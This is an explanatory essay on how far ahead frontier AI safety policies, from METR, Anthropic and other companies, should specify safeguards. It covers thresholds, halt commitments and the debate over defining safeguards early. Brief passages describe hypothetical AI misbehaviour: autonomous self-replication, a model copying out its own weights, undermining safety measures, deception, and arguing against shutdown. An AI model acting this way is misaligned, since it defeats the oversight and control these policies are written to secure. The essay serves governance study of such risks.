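# METR's view on how far ahead frontier safety policies should specify safeguards

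## What METR proposed in 2023 and what it left for later

METR (pronounced "meter", and short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI systems and studies whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It started as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, the research group of the computer scientist Paul Christiano. According to METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, the team announced on 19 September 2023 that it would split off, and it took its present name on 4 December. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, posted on 26 September that year, proposed that AI developers make building stronger models conditional on the safeguards they have in place. METR is funded mostly by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models.

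Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had published the first such policy a week before the post. Anthropic (2023) thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". These documents are generally called frontier safety policies. METR's 2023 term was "responsible scaling policy", or RSP, which Anthropic still uses for its own. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, eleven other companies have since adopted similar documents. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have also built on them.

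Suppose a developer is writing a frontier safety policy, and its models can find small bugs in software but cannot attack a power grid. The developer writes in it that a model able to black out a city would be too dangerous to run under its present precautions. It could also specify what precautions would be enough: the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) must be on machines that a foreign intelligence service could not break into, and an outside team must have tried to break in and failed. Or it could promise to specify the precautions when its models get close to that ability. Specifying safeguards early is called advance definition, and leaving them to later versions of the policy is called iterative definition. No single METR statement appears to settle how much of each a good policy needs, so readers have to piece together METR's position, starting with the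 2023 post.

### Thresholds, safeguards and halts

The ability to black out a city is an example of a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a policy calls for stronger safeguards. Safeguards come in two broad kinds. Security measures stop outsiders, or conceivably the model itself, from stealing the weights. Deployment measures stop people who have access to the model from doing harm with it, for instance by training it to refuse certain requests or monitoring what users ask. In 2023, METR called all of these "protective measures".

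Anthropic arranged its safeguards in numbered tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-1 was for models that clearly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, which was for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to help an attacker much. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to replicate on their own. Strictly, the number refers to a set of safeguards, but people also use "an ASL-3 model" to mean a model whose abilities call for that set. Anthropic left ASL-4 for later, which drew both praise and complaints. The tiers are no longer central to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and version 3.4 puts its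 notes on them in an appendix.

A tiered policy like this needs a rule for when a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards exist. In its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay releasing new models whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to comply with the matching tier. This promise, called a halt commitment, backs up the basic if-then commitment of these policies, which is that if a model reaches a stated capability, then stated safeguards will be in place.

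A developer that has firmly committed to halting at a threshold does not strictly need to know, years ahead, which safeguards would let it resume. The weaker that commitment is, the more important it is to have written the safeguards down in advance.

### The five components

Under METR's definition, an RSP states how capable a model the developer can safely manage using the protective measures it already has, and when deploying or scaling any further would be too dangerous without better ones. "Scaling" here includes better tools, prompting and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) as well as bigger training runs.

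METR argued that conditional promises could appeal to people who disagree about the danger. People who fear catastrophe should expect the tests to find dangerous capabilities and development to stop, while people who think those fears are overblown should expect the tests to find nothing and development to continue. METR added the condition that the evaluations must be accurate enough. Elsewhere in the post, it said that the science of evaluations was very new, and that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch early warning signs without constantly raising false alarms.

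A good RSP, in METR's summary, answers questions under five headings:

- Limits: which specific observations about dangerous capabilities would show that further scaling is, or strongly might be, unsafe?
- Protections: which parts of the developer's "current protective measures" does it need in order to keep catastrophic risks contained?
- Evaluation: what procedures will promptly catch early warning signs?
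- Response: if capabilities pass the limits and protections cannot improve quickly, is the developer prepared to pause, and to handle any dangerous model with enough caution?
- Accountability: how will the developer make sure that it keeps its commitments, that others can check, that third parties can criticise, and that nobody changes the policy in a rushed or opaque way?

Taken literally, the word "current" under Protections means a developer could answer all five questions without describing any safeguards for a threshold its models have not reached. It could list the capabilities it cannot yet handle and the precautions it relies on today, then promise to pause if its models reach those capabilities before its precautions improve. The definition of an RSP similarly pairs current measures with conditions for stopping.

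Elsewhere in the post, however, METR asked for more. It wrote that to adopt an RSP, a developer has to move from broad principles to specific commitments. The developer must decide which dangerous capabilities its present measures could not safely handle, and what changes and improvements it would need to handle them. It can then work out which tests are most crucial and which protective measures are most urgent to "improve and plan ahead for". Developers would therefore have to think about later-stage safeguards before the capabilities arrive. METR's reason was that a company cannot start building what it will need in time if it does not know what that is.

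The scope of the demand is less clear. METR wrote that developers must determine their position, but not that they must publish a full specification. The requirement applied to the capabilities that a developer has set as its limits, and METR did not ask for several tiers beyond those. It also did not say how detailed the position must be, so "much better security than we have" and a page of engineering requirements might both count. METR seems to have wanted developers to plan at least one step past their present safeguards, and to have left open how much of the plan belongs in the policy.

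Readers at the time sometimes conflated METR's ideal with Anthropic's policy. Zvi Mowshowitz's review of company policies, *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), quotes a complaint about this from Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. Habryka thought there was one real RSP, Anthropic's, and a "platonic ideal of an RSP" in the minds of people at ARC Evals, and that the debate kept mixing them up. Anthropic's decision to put off defining ASL-4 therefore does not show that METR thought this was the right approach, even though METR had advised the company.

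### Bioweapons, self-replication and extinction

METR's examples are more informative than its list of components because they show where it named safeguards and where it didn't. METR called its answers best guesses in an ongoing area of research and offered them mainly as illustrations, so they can't be treated as a formal standard. Still, some examples are much more detailed than others.

METR's 2023 proposal is most specific about bioweapons. METR worried that a future model could guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols, making expertise widely available. It set two requirements for the developer of such a model. First, the developer must prevent users, including its own staff, from getting the model's help with bioweapons, whether through usage restrictions, monitoring or very reliable training to refuse. Second, its information security must be strong enough for it to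 be confident that no malicious actor could steal the weights. If the developer cannot prevent misuse, it must not deploy the model, even internally. If it cannot prevent theft, it must secure the weights as well as it can and build no further models with such capabilities until its security is good enough. A developer that meets both requirements may continue, and METR noted that the same model would probably be very useful for medical research.

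Even for the security of model weights, METR specified results and left the methods open. It was also unclear about which attackers the security had to stop. It first asked for confidence that "no malicious actors" could steal the weights, then a few lines later wrote of security against theft by terrorists. The first standard is much higher, because a state's intelligence service can do things that a terrorist cell cannot.

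The second example is autonomous replication and adaptation, METR's term for an AI agent's capacity to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles in the real world. METR pictured computer worms that spread by tricking people as well as by exploiting software flaws, grow to millions of copies, and might be impractical to shut down if even a few humans helped them. METR named strong information security as the safeguard, this time partly to stop the model from copying out its own weights. In the longer run, assurance of alignment (good evidence that a system will not act against its developers' intentions) might provide some of the protection. By then, society might also be able to keep rogue copies under control with the help of many other capable AI systems that keep each other in check.

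This is vaguer than the bioweapons case. METR wrote "and/or" between security and alignment, and did not explain what would count as assurance of alignment or who would judge it. If the capability came before the safeguards, the developer would take "decisive action", which could mean confining the system to extremely secure settings, pausing development, or both. A company could base a sensible policy on this, but it would have to supply most of the content itself.

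METR named no safeguards for the most dangerous AI systems, those that could cause human extinction or that could automate AI research and so quickly produce systems capable of causing it. It wrote that sufficient protection would be "extraordinarily hard" and might require fundamental progress in AI safety and information security research, which could take a long and unpredictable time. In place of a list of safeguards, METR suggested that an RSP "might commit to an indefinite pause" until that research had progressed far enough.

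The wording suggests that how much detail METR wanted depended on whether the safeguards were known, rather than on how near the threshold was. In this last case, METR described the protective measures as very far from what anyone could achieve at the time, but did not describe the capabilities as far away. It left the safeguards undefined because nobody knew what they were, and that could remain true when the capability is close. Automated AI research is an uncomfortable example, since METR published reviews of Anthropic's own assessments of that risk in both May and November 2026.

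### Revising the policy

METR did not expect anyone to get this right the first time. It hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong initial RSP within months. Outsiders would then compare, criticise and stress-test the policies, while the developers learned from following their own rules and settled "a large number of details". Regulators could eventually draw on the resulting practices, although METR thought outsiders would probably want higher standards than companies had set for themselves. The details METR listed as unsettled included which protective measures go with which dangerous capabilities. Defining safeguards in advance would require settling this, so in 2023 METR accepted that early policies would be incomplete on this point.

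The accountability component limits how a developer may fill in the safeguards it left for later. Third parties must have a chance to object, and changes must not be rushed or opaque. A company that first writes down its safeguards in the week its model crosses the threshold may technically have followed iterative definition, but it has left critics no time to find flaws and engineers no time to build anything. However, METR set no minimum notice period, and its summary of components doesn't indicate whether a month is enough or a year is needed.

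### The clause about rivals

METR also said that a policy could include a clause letting the developer continue scaling without adequate safeguards in some scenarios. It wanted to avoid cautious companies slowing down while incautious ones moved ahead as fast as they could. To invoke the clause, a developer must believe that the risks from other actors' continued scaling are unacceptably high, and it must have exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive advocacy for regulation. While it continues scaling, it must work with governments on immediate limits that would bind every developer, itself included. It must also tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it is invoking the clause, that its scaling is no longer safe, and that the catastrophic risks are immediate.

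Mowshowitz reports that a critic named Simeon objected to provisions of this type, calling them the "White Knight Clause" because every developer can point to a more reckless one and claim to be the safe choice. Mowshowitz himself thought that a company that races ahead unsafely should have to break its policy to do so, and accept the consequences. METR's version partly addresses the objection by requiring the developer to admit openly that what it is doing is dangerous, but the policy still permits the developer to do it.

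The exception for rivals also weakens METR's answer for extinction-level capabilities, which consisted only of a promise to pause indefinitely. A developer that adopts both provisions has no defined safeguards at the most dangerous threshold and can lift its pause under competitive pressure. METR did not discuss how the two provisions fit together.

### The October 2023 edit

METR revised the post on 26 October, a month after publication, in response to readers. Some had worried that people would think it was presenting RSPs as a good substitute for regulation, or conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause, if one could be achieved globally and reliably. In the revision, METR states that voluntary commitments will not be enough to contain the risks and that it does not intend RSPs to replace regulation, "now or in the future". It calls RSPs a first step that safety-minded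 companies could take themselves. METR also replaced the phrase "pragmatic middle ground", which it had used to describe RSPs, with "broad appeal". One commenter in Mowshowitz's review had disliked the original phrase because it assumed that compromise was the best way forward.

In a footnote, METR said that views on regulation and pauses varied within the organisation, and pointed readers to Christiano and to Beth Barnes, who led ARC Evals. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) argued that very good RSPs could cut the risk perhaps tenfold, and that a durable, enforced global pause covering computing hardware would cut it further but was politically unlikely. Barnes appears to have gone further in a comment on Christiano's piece. The copy consulted does not name the commenter, but Mowshowitz credits its remarks on testing methods to Barnes. The commenter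 agreed that an individual company could defend continuing, but thought that continuing was not sensible for the world as a whole: "I would not be open-sourcing or scaling up current systems."

These are personal opinions, mostly about whether to pause. One passage in Christiano's post does concern the timing of safeguards, and it deserves some weight because METR credits Christiano with much of the intellectual content and design of RSPs. Christiano wrote that developers should set out "a roadmap for the relationship between dangerous capabilities and necessary protective measures", and should have responses ready in case capabilities pass dangerous limits while the protections fall short of the roadmap. Protections can only fall short of a roadmap that already exists, so this passage leans further towards defining safeguards in advance than anything in METR's five components.

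## The case for defining safeguards early and the case for waiting

The argument over timing began with Anthropic's first policy, which defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and left ASL-4 for later. In its general statement, Anthropic committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", a promise that people on both sides have described loosely. Its detailed commitments covered only a definition of ASL-4 capabilities and a set of tests for warning signs, both due before Anthropic continued training any model that had set off the ASL-3 tests. They did not cover ASL-4 safeguards. Yet the announcement that accompanied the policy said Anthropic had committed to writing the ASL-4 "measures" before reaching ASL-3. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similarly broad promise to governments that autumn, saying in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) that ASL-4 "must be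 rigorously defined" by the time ASL-3 arrived.

The policy's commitment to halt training covered the safeguards. If a model was close to the next level of risk, Anthropic would not resume training until it had defined that level and put the matching protections against theft and escape in place. On the narrow reading, Anthropic could go on training ASL-3 models with no ASL-4 safeguards in its policy, provided it stopped when ASL-4 came close. The ambiguity persisted in a later exchange, when Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the policy, rebutted a critic by pointing out that a newer version clearly specified the ASL-4 thresholds. The narrow promise covered only thresholds, but a reader of the announcement would have expected safeguards too.

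Anthropic published a guess at the safeguards for ASL-4 models. Stealing such a model should be prohibitively costly for a state, even with help from a significant number of employees and the model itself. The company should be able to make an "affirmative case" that the model would not try to undermine its safety measures, and outside auditors should verify the arrangements. Anthropic warned that its ideas about the higher levels would probably differ greatly from the final version.

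### The case for defining safeguards early

Critics complained that a promise to write something later is very easy to keep. In Habryka and Greenblatt's *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023), both participants called Anthropic's policy an "IOU" on the questions that mattered most. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought this was probably acceptable. He saw about a 60% chance that Anthropic would produce ASL-4 tests and some specific-sounding safeguards within two years, assuming no model reached ASL-3 first. Oliver Habryka roughly agreed with that estimate but was alarmed by the remaining 40% chance that Anthropic would gain goodwill from the policy and then not follow through.

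Others in the forum debates argued that the promise required very little. Anthropic could announce that it would align ASL-4 systems with an updated version of its existing training method, add that its security would improve further, and claim to have kept its word. These critics wanted commitments that a company could fail to meet, such as a test with a required score, or a minimum sum that a state would have to spend to steal the weights, confirmed by an independent team. One defender accepted the word "IOU" but replied that this was intentional, because developers can only see so far ahead and should therefore set the rules bit by bit. That is a fair defence of waiting, but it concedes the critics' point, since a deadline for writing a standard does not make the standard strict.

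Defining safeguards early also gives outsiders something specific to criticize. Anthropic's stated security goal for ASL-3 was that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights and that states could not do so "without significant expense". In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, Simeon Campos (posting as simeon_c, 2023) argued that this goal left a significant chance of Russia or China stealing the model, and asked what would happen if they did. Critics could not challenge ASL-4 as strongly, because Anthropic had published only a sketch that it expected to replace.

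Defining safeguards early also gives companies more time to prepare. Anthropic thought its ASL-3 requirements might start to apply within a year or two, and that ASL-4 security would probably need new research and "multiple years of advance planning". If the company waited until a model approached ASL-4 before settling the requirements, it would have to either stop training for years while it did the work or rely on work it had begun from a guess. Anthropic said it published its guess at the requirements to help it prepare early. Amodei's remarks suggest that firm requirements do more than a guess to prompt preparation. Anthropic's security, red-teaming and interpretability teams, among others, had to expand their hiring greatly to have a reasonable chance of meeting the ASL-3 standard on time.

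Commercial pressure is another reason to write the standard early. Habryka doubted that anyone could devise safety benchmarks able to withstand "billions to trillions of dollars of economic pressure". Hubinger favoured waiting on some of the hardest requirements, but he also gave a reason to expect this pressure to grow. He argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that companies and governments give up possible future value much more readily than value they already have, so strict conditions are easier to win for models that do not exist yet. By the same reasoning, a developer that waits until a model is ready to sell before defining its safeguards will be defining them when strict ones cost it the most.

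simeon_c was also sceptical of the reassurance that companies would raise their ambitions over time, and asked for an example of any industry doing so within five years. Aviation had managed it, but over decades and after many crashes.

Campos proposed setting explicit risk thresholds rather than writing a longer list of safeguards. In ordinary risk management, an organisation first states the likelihood and severity of harm it will accept, then adds protections until its estimated risk falls below that level. American nuclear regulators, for instance, require reactor designs to meet a theoretical limit of one core-damage accident in 10,000 years. Anthropic had instead called some dangers "unlikely", which could mean one in ten or one in a thousand. Campos also objected that Anthropic had settled on ASL-3 safeguards while still measuring the biological risk they were supposed to contain.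 On this view, defining safeguards early is of little use if nobody has said what they must achieve. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, which compares Anthropic's policy with British government guidance, also put verifiable risk thresholds among its top recommendations.

Such numbers are much harder to estimate for AI than for reactors. Campos asked some forecasters and safety researchers for the annual chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, and got answers above 1%, and as high as 5%. An informal poll like that mostly reflects what its respondents already believe. Campos replied that nuclear engineers in the 1970s also had to estimate the risk of rare and poorly understood accidents, and that the industry became more careful with practice.

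### The case for waiting

Anthropic's main argument for waiting was that nobody had built an ASL-4 system. The highest biosafety levels cover germs that scientists can already study, but anyone writing ASL-4 rules in 2023 had to imagine the system they were containing. Anthropic wrote that an attempt to define every future level "would almost certainly not stand the test of time". It listed unresolved disagreements about which threats were realistic, which capabilities mattered, how much added risk was meaningful and how to test for any of it. Amodei added that overall progress was predictable but the arrival of any particular skill was not.

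Waiting may also give developers better tools for designing safeguards. In its announcement, Anthropic said that a developer that had paused before reaching the next level could use its strongest permitted models to develop safety features for that level. It expected "rapid iteration and course correction" to be necessary in any case.

Hubinger distinguished capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something if it tried, from safety evaluations, which test whether it would try. A safety evaluation might test, for example, whether a model would ever attempt to talk people out of shutting it down. Hubinger thought developers could already run capability evaluations reliably, with fine-tuning and careful engineering. Nobody knew how to run safety evaluations well. A policy for models that might be able to seize control from humans needs safety evaluations, so Hubinger wanted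 each policy to contain "an explicitly empty hole" at that level. Researchers would fill it once they could understand a model's internal workings well enough to rule out deception, and the developer could not scale past that level until they did.

This is a stronger position than asking critics to be patient, because the developer must stop until the blank is filled. But Hubinger's argument covers only evidence about the intentions of models capable of a takeover. It gives no reason to delay deciding how well to protect the model weights.

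Some commenters on Hubinger's post feared that a premature standard would be worse than none. One warned that under pressure for results, people would fill the blanks with "the appearance of understanding rather than understanding itself". Another thought that a test of understanding written into a policy in 2023 would measure the wrong thing. A third commenter, under *RSPs are pauses done right*, listed what a good policy should contain, including named safeguards and reasons to believe they would work. Someone replied that ARC Evals and Anthropic had omitted these because writing such a policy was "a hard open problem". The commenter agreed but still complained that ARC had communicated this badly.

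Wrong requirements are also awkward to remove, because dropping a useless requirement looks to outsiders much like weakening the policy. Habryka distinguished a document that predicts what a company will do from one that binds it, and suspected that companies avoid real commitments when they expect never to be able to take them back. Greenblatt suggested that a policy could have some binding sections and others marked as best guesses, as Anthropic's already did.

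That suggestion answers much of the worry about getting things wrong. A developer can publish a guess years ahead, labelled as one, so that critics can find its flaws and engineers can start work. One commenter on Hubinger's post asked for this kind of guess, in the form of tentative ASL-4 tests and a safety plan using only current science. If Anthropic believed the plan would not be good enough, the commenter wanted it to say so. But a guess isn't binding, so the developer could still settle on weaker safeguards later.

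### Where Christiano and Painter stood

METR has not formally taken a side in this dispute. Its *Published company policies* says that even the sample policies METR has drafted are "illustrative only and do not represent recommendations". Two people close to its work, Christiano and METR's policy director, Chris Painter, have gone further in public.

Christiano approved of Anthropic's promise about ASL-4 and of its preliminary guess about what that level would require. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* lists the promise among the policy's most valuable features, describing it as a requirement to publish a definition and a testing protocol, with board approval, before scaling past ASL-3. Christiano expected the security in Anthropic's sketch to be extremely difficult to achieve and thought the affirmative case would need new science, but still wanted Anthropic to say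 more. Christiano thought more clarity about ASL-4, where possible, would be "a major improvement" because people could then examine and debate the conditions. Where it was not possible, Christiano thought Anthropic should say more concretely how it would review proposed safeguards and decide whether they were adequate.

Christiano therefore accepted some iterative definition of safeguards, but he held that a developer that cannot yet describe its safeguards should publicly describe the procedure for judging them. Anthropic's procedure was publication and board approval. Christiano called this much better than nothing but preferred effective independent oversight.

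Painter discussed the practical difficulties in a talk to a security conference, *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025). The examples in the talk divide fairly clearly into easier and harder commitments, though Painter did not formally sort them. Bioweapons and cyberattacks by unskilled people are the easier cases. Both call for the two safeguards in METR's 2023 bioweapons example, which are reliable refusals and security against theft of the model, since a thief could train the refusals away. Companies can define the security commitment using a published scale from the research organisation RAND, on which SL3 means roughly strong enough to deter hacking groups that no state backs. Painter found that companies seldom asked why they needed these measures. They had plenty of security experts and mainly wanted to know what other companies had committed to.

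Automated AI research is much harder to write a commitment for. If a model can improve AI systems on its own, its developer can no longer confidently rule out any of the other dangerous capabilities in the next system. Painter thought the developer might then need security against states, or arguments that the model is aligned or under control, which "might not be technically possible even today". Experts disagree about whether a company can keep out a determined state, or for how long. Staffing is another obstacle, because some companies reach the frontier with fewer than 30 employees, and someone had told Painter that meeting the proposed security requirements might mean taking the whole team off research.

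The trigger for these commitments was becoming unreliable too. Developers had mostly argued that their models were safe because they were not capable enough to be dangerous. METR's own RE-Bench study had given AI agents research tasks meant to fill a human expert's eight-hour day, and the agents did about as well as the humans did in their first two hours. Painter expected such tests to stop working as evidence of safety, and wanted companies to prepare safety cases based on monitoring, control and alignment. This strengthens the argument for early definition, although Painter did not say so. A missing safeguard does little harm while a developer can show that its model is too weak to be dangerous. Once the developer can no longer show this, the case for safety depends entirely on the safeguards, and somebody must already have worked out which ones are sufficient.

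Painter described the result of a good policy as "a kind of roadmap into the future", setting out what a company needs by the time each capability arrives. Painter had also seen such policies lead companies to hire for security and safety work, because executives realised this work could one day limit how fast they built new models. These remarks come close to endorsing defining safeguards early. But Painter's draft goals for METR's policy team in 2025 were closer scrutiny of companies' tests and clearer terms for abandoning the commitments in an emergency, and did not include getting companies to specify later-stage safeguards sooner.

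### What the choice depends on

Much of the disagreement is about whether a developer can state a requirement as an outcome before it knows how to achieve it. A developer can do this for theft, as Anthropic did when its ASL-3 goal named the attackers and the result and its ASL-4 sketch did the same for states. A hired team can then test the defenses by trying to break in. Christiano singled out the ASL-3 goal for praise, and METR's bioweapons example in 2023 took the same form. Alignment is harder to specify this way. A commenter on Amodei's remarks noted that an "affirmative case" could mean near-formal guarantees about the model or merely that testers had failed to break its safeguards with existing techniques, so a developer that writes only the phrase into its policy can choose either meaning. The case for waiting is therefore good for evidence of alignment but weak for security, where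 lead times are also longest.

The disagreement also depends on whether a commitment to halt is credible enough to substitute for the missing definition of safeguards. If it is, the omission mainly hurts the developer, which cannot proceed until it has defined them. Anthropic's 2023 terms were fairly strong on paper. The company promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and said that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable, although it reserved the right to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency. There were still good reasons to doubt that such commitments would hold. Hubinger's hopeful scenario depended on governments turning the policies into law. At the start of 2025, a commenter looking back thought voluntary commitments were unlikely to make companies pause on their own until they were reasonably safe. Another commenter under *RSPs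 are pauses done right* quoted a podcast interview with Holden Karnofsky, whom METR had thanked for help with framing its 2023 post. Karnofsky denied that the idea had ever been to promise a pause "no matter what everyone else is doing".

Painter thought developers would quite likely feel pressure to cross their own red lines because a rival was doing so, and mainly hoped that any that did would admit it. If the people who helped shape these policies did not count on developers to pause unilaterally, a commitment to halt is a poor substitute for written safeguards.

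It also matters who checks the definition once the developer writes it. Under Anthropic's first policy, the board approved changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel with no financial stake in the company. simeon_c wanted an independent body to choose the experts who would judge whether the safeguards were adequate. Painter worried that companies would release detailed test results that no qualified outsider read, so publication alone may not achieve much. Greenblatt suggested that critics could withhold their endorsement until they saw the ASL-4 standard. Habryka replied that this would work less well each year, because most people in AI safety already worked for the companies and outside critics were losing influence. If Habryka is right, a developer that defines its safeguards late will face reviewers with less power to reject them.

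## How far ahead company policies specify safeguards

At a government summit on AI in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models, and four more joined later. METR began comparing the frameworks that August in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), which covered the three detailed policies that existed then, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By March 2025, Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI had also published policies, giving METR twelve to compare. The latest edition, released on 9 December 2025, covers the same twelve companies.

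### What METR counts

METR looks for elements that the policies share, explains each one briefly, and quotes passages on it from the companies' documents. The December edition lists nine: capability thresholds, security for model weights, deployment safeguards, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, efforts to draw out a model's full abilities in tests, the timing of tests, accountability, and updates to the policy.

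In December, METR found that nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, eight set conditions for halting development, and all twelve included an update process. Since March, xAI had been added to the count for halting deployment and Nvidia to the count for halting development. xAI's policy requires a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry before release. Nvidia's policy mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" in one sentence. METR counts each of these the same as a detailed promise to stop, so its totals show how many companies address a subject but not how firmly they commit.

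None of the nine elements is about whether a company has defined safeguards for thresholds its models have not reached. A company can appear under both security and deployment safeguards by describing what it does today. Amazon, for example, promises to implement "a set of" safety and security measures once a model crosses a threshold, then illustrates them with its current practices. The passages METR quotes often show that standards for the highest levels don't exist yet, even though METR's conclusion mentions companies halting if their safeguards cannot meet "predefined standards".

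In a footnote, METR calls the comparison "descriptive, not prescriptive" and states that it does not represent METR's recommendations, so this gap does not show what METR prefers. METR also warns that listing a policy in its online index does not endorse the policy's substance. In explaining the purpose of halt commitments, METR gives the case of a novel risk for which the necessary safeguards "are entirely absent". METR therefore recognised that a company might reach a threshold with no safeguards in place, and described halting as the response.

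### What six of the policies specify

The passages METR quotes are long enough to show roughly where several companies stopped specifying.

| Company | Specified in advance | Left for later |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Criteria for ASL-3 security and deployment safeguards | The threshold and safeguards for cyber operations |
| OpenAI | Security practices and safeguard guidelines for its High level | Safeguards for its Critical level, with a halt to development until they are specified |
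| Google DeepMind | A recommended security level for each main threshold | Deployment safeguards, which a safety case must justify |
| G42 | Four levels of safeguards, described mainly by the attacker to be resisted | The next capability threshold, which G42 defines once a model reaches the current one |
| Microsoft | Examples of safeguards for high-risk models | Firm requirements for critical-risk models, for which it lists only likely ones |
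| Magic | Security aims and two examples of deployment safeguards | The full list of deployment safeguards |

METR chose these passages to illustrate shared elements, so a policy may contain more than they show. They also date from December 2025, and Anthropic has since replaced version 2.2 of its policy. Other rows may be out of date too, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise to review their policies at least once a year and Microsoft discusses changes every six months.

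OpenAI's policy has the clearest break between levels. In cybersecurity, a High model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, while a Critical model could, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The policy requires security practices in six areas for High models, including access management and auditing. If a model is Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Hubinger similarly wanted policies to deliberately leave some safeguards unspecified, but OpenAI does this for security as well.

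G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has by contrast written down safeguards for levels it has not reached, but not all the capabilities that would trigger them. Its top two security levels are also hard to tell apart. Levels 3 and 4 must both resist concerted, state-backed attempts to steal model weights, but only Level 3 also mentions key algorithmic secrets, so read literally, the higher level protects slightly less.

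Google DeepMind treats security safeguards separately from deployment safeguards. For security, it uses the RAND scale that Painter described. It recommends Level 2, meant to stop most opportunistic professional attackers, for models that cross its thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. It recommends Level 3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI development, and Level 4, meant to stop most standard operations by leading state-level hackers, for models that could replace any team at Google working on AI capabilities. It says the whole field must adopt Level 4, so it has not promised to meet that standard alone.

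Under Google DeepMind's deployment procedure, staff develop safeguards and a safety case together, and a governance body decides before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The procedure deliberately defines safeguards iteratively, with the stated purpose of "iterative and flexible tailoring of mitigations to each risk and use case". It applies even to bioweapons, for which METR was able to state a required result in 2023.

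Anthropic gives a different reason for waiting to specify safeguards for cyber operations. By the time a model has the relevant abilities, evidence may show that the ASL-3 standard is unnecessary, perhaps because defenders can use the same abilities. Nobody can rule that out in advance, but it supports setting a provisional standard that is easy to withdraw as much as it supports having none.

Microsoft comes closest to following Greenblatt's suggestion of giving a guess and labelling it as one. It says that protecting critical-risk models will require more work on security, which will probably include measures such as tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights. Engineers could start on these measures now. Microsoft also promises to pause if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce.

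Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, must add a full set of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to its policy once one of its models passes 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. It must do this before substantial further development or public release. This is a better way to defer the details than a general promise to update the policy, because outsiders can tell when they are due.

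### Whether companies came to specify more

Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind appear in both METR's August 2024 and December 2025 editions. Between the two, Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies became much more detailed about the level just above their original safeguards. In the first edition, Anthropic's ASL-3 deployment standard had two short requirements, on misuse prevention and expert testing. By December 2025, Anthropic had seven criteria, including a process for fixing newly discovered ways around the safeguards. OpenAI had gone from three security measures that a High model "might require" to the six required areas.

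By then, however, ASL-3 and High safeguards were already in use, at least for biology. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy written that August, notes that the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had all taken precautions because these models might have reached their thresholds for biological weapons. The later-stage safeguards were now those for ASL-4 and Critical.

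The policies show much less sign of progress on safeguards for higher capability levels. OpenAI originally promised that by the time a model reached Critical, it would have enough safeguards to bring the remaining risk back down to High. The newer policy openly leaves those safeguards unspecified and requires a halt. This is more candid and easier to check, but it defines no more than the old policy did. METR's first edition quoted the call for outside audits in Anthropic's ASL-4 sketch, while the December edition quotes nothing about ASL-4 safeguards.

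Google DeepMind became more definite about security and less definite about deployment. In 2024 it listed five security levels by their methods. The highest kept weights on specialised hardware, out of human reach. It now states security goals and matches them to thresholds, and expects the methods to "evolve substantially". It dropped its four illustrative levels of deployment safeguards. The highest had called for high confidence that nobody could access a dangerous capability, which the company described as an open research problem.

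Google DeepMind's commitment to halt also became looser. In 2024, if a model reached a warning threshold before its safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or deployment, or add protocols to ensure that no model crossed the real threshold unprotected. The later policy instead gives examples of when the risk is acceptable, such as when security matches what others apply to similar models.

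The three companies added a lot about the level their models were reaching but, apart from Google DeepMind's security goals, little about the next level. This is roughly to be expected under iterative definition, and it means that critics could make the same complaint for years. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) lists open-ended upper thresholds among researchers' main objections to these policies and gives Anthropic's undefined ASL-4 thresholds as the example.

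### An independent scoring of the policies

SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' risk management, examined the same twelve companies using a more formal method and reached a similar conclusion. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored each policy from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers each scored different criteria, and two others checked the scores for consistency. Policies received lower marks for discretionary wording such as "we may consider" than for firm promises.

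Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues found that companies tend to promise to develop safeguards rather than specify them in advance. They accepted that this may be pragmatic given technical uncertainty, but noted that it limits what outsiders can assess before the danger arises.

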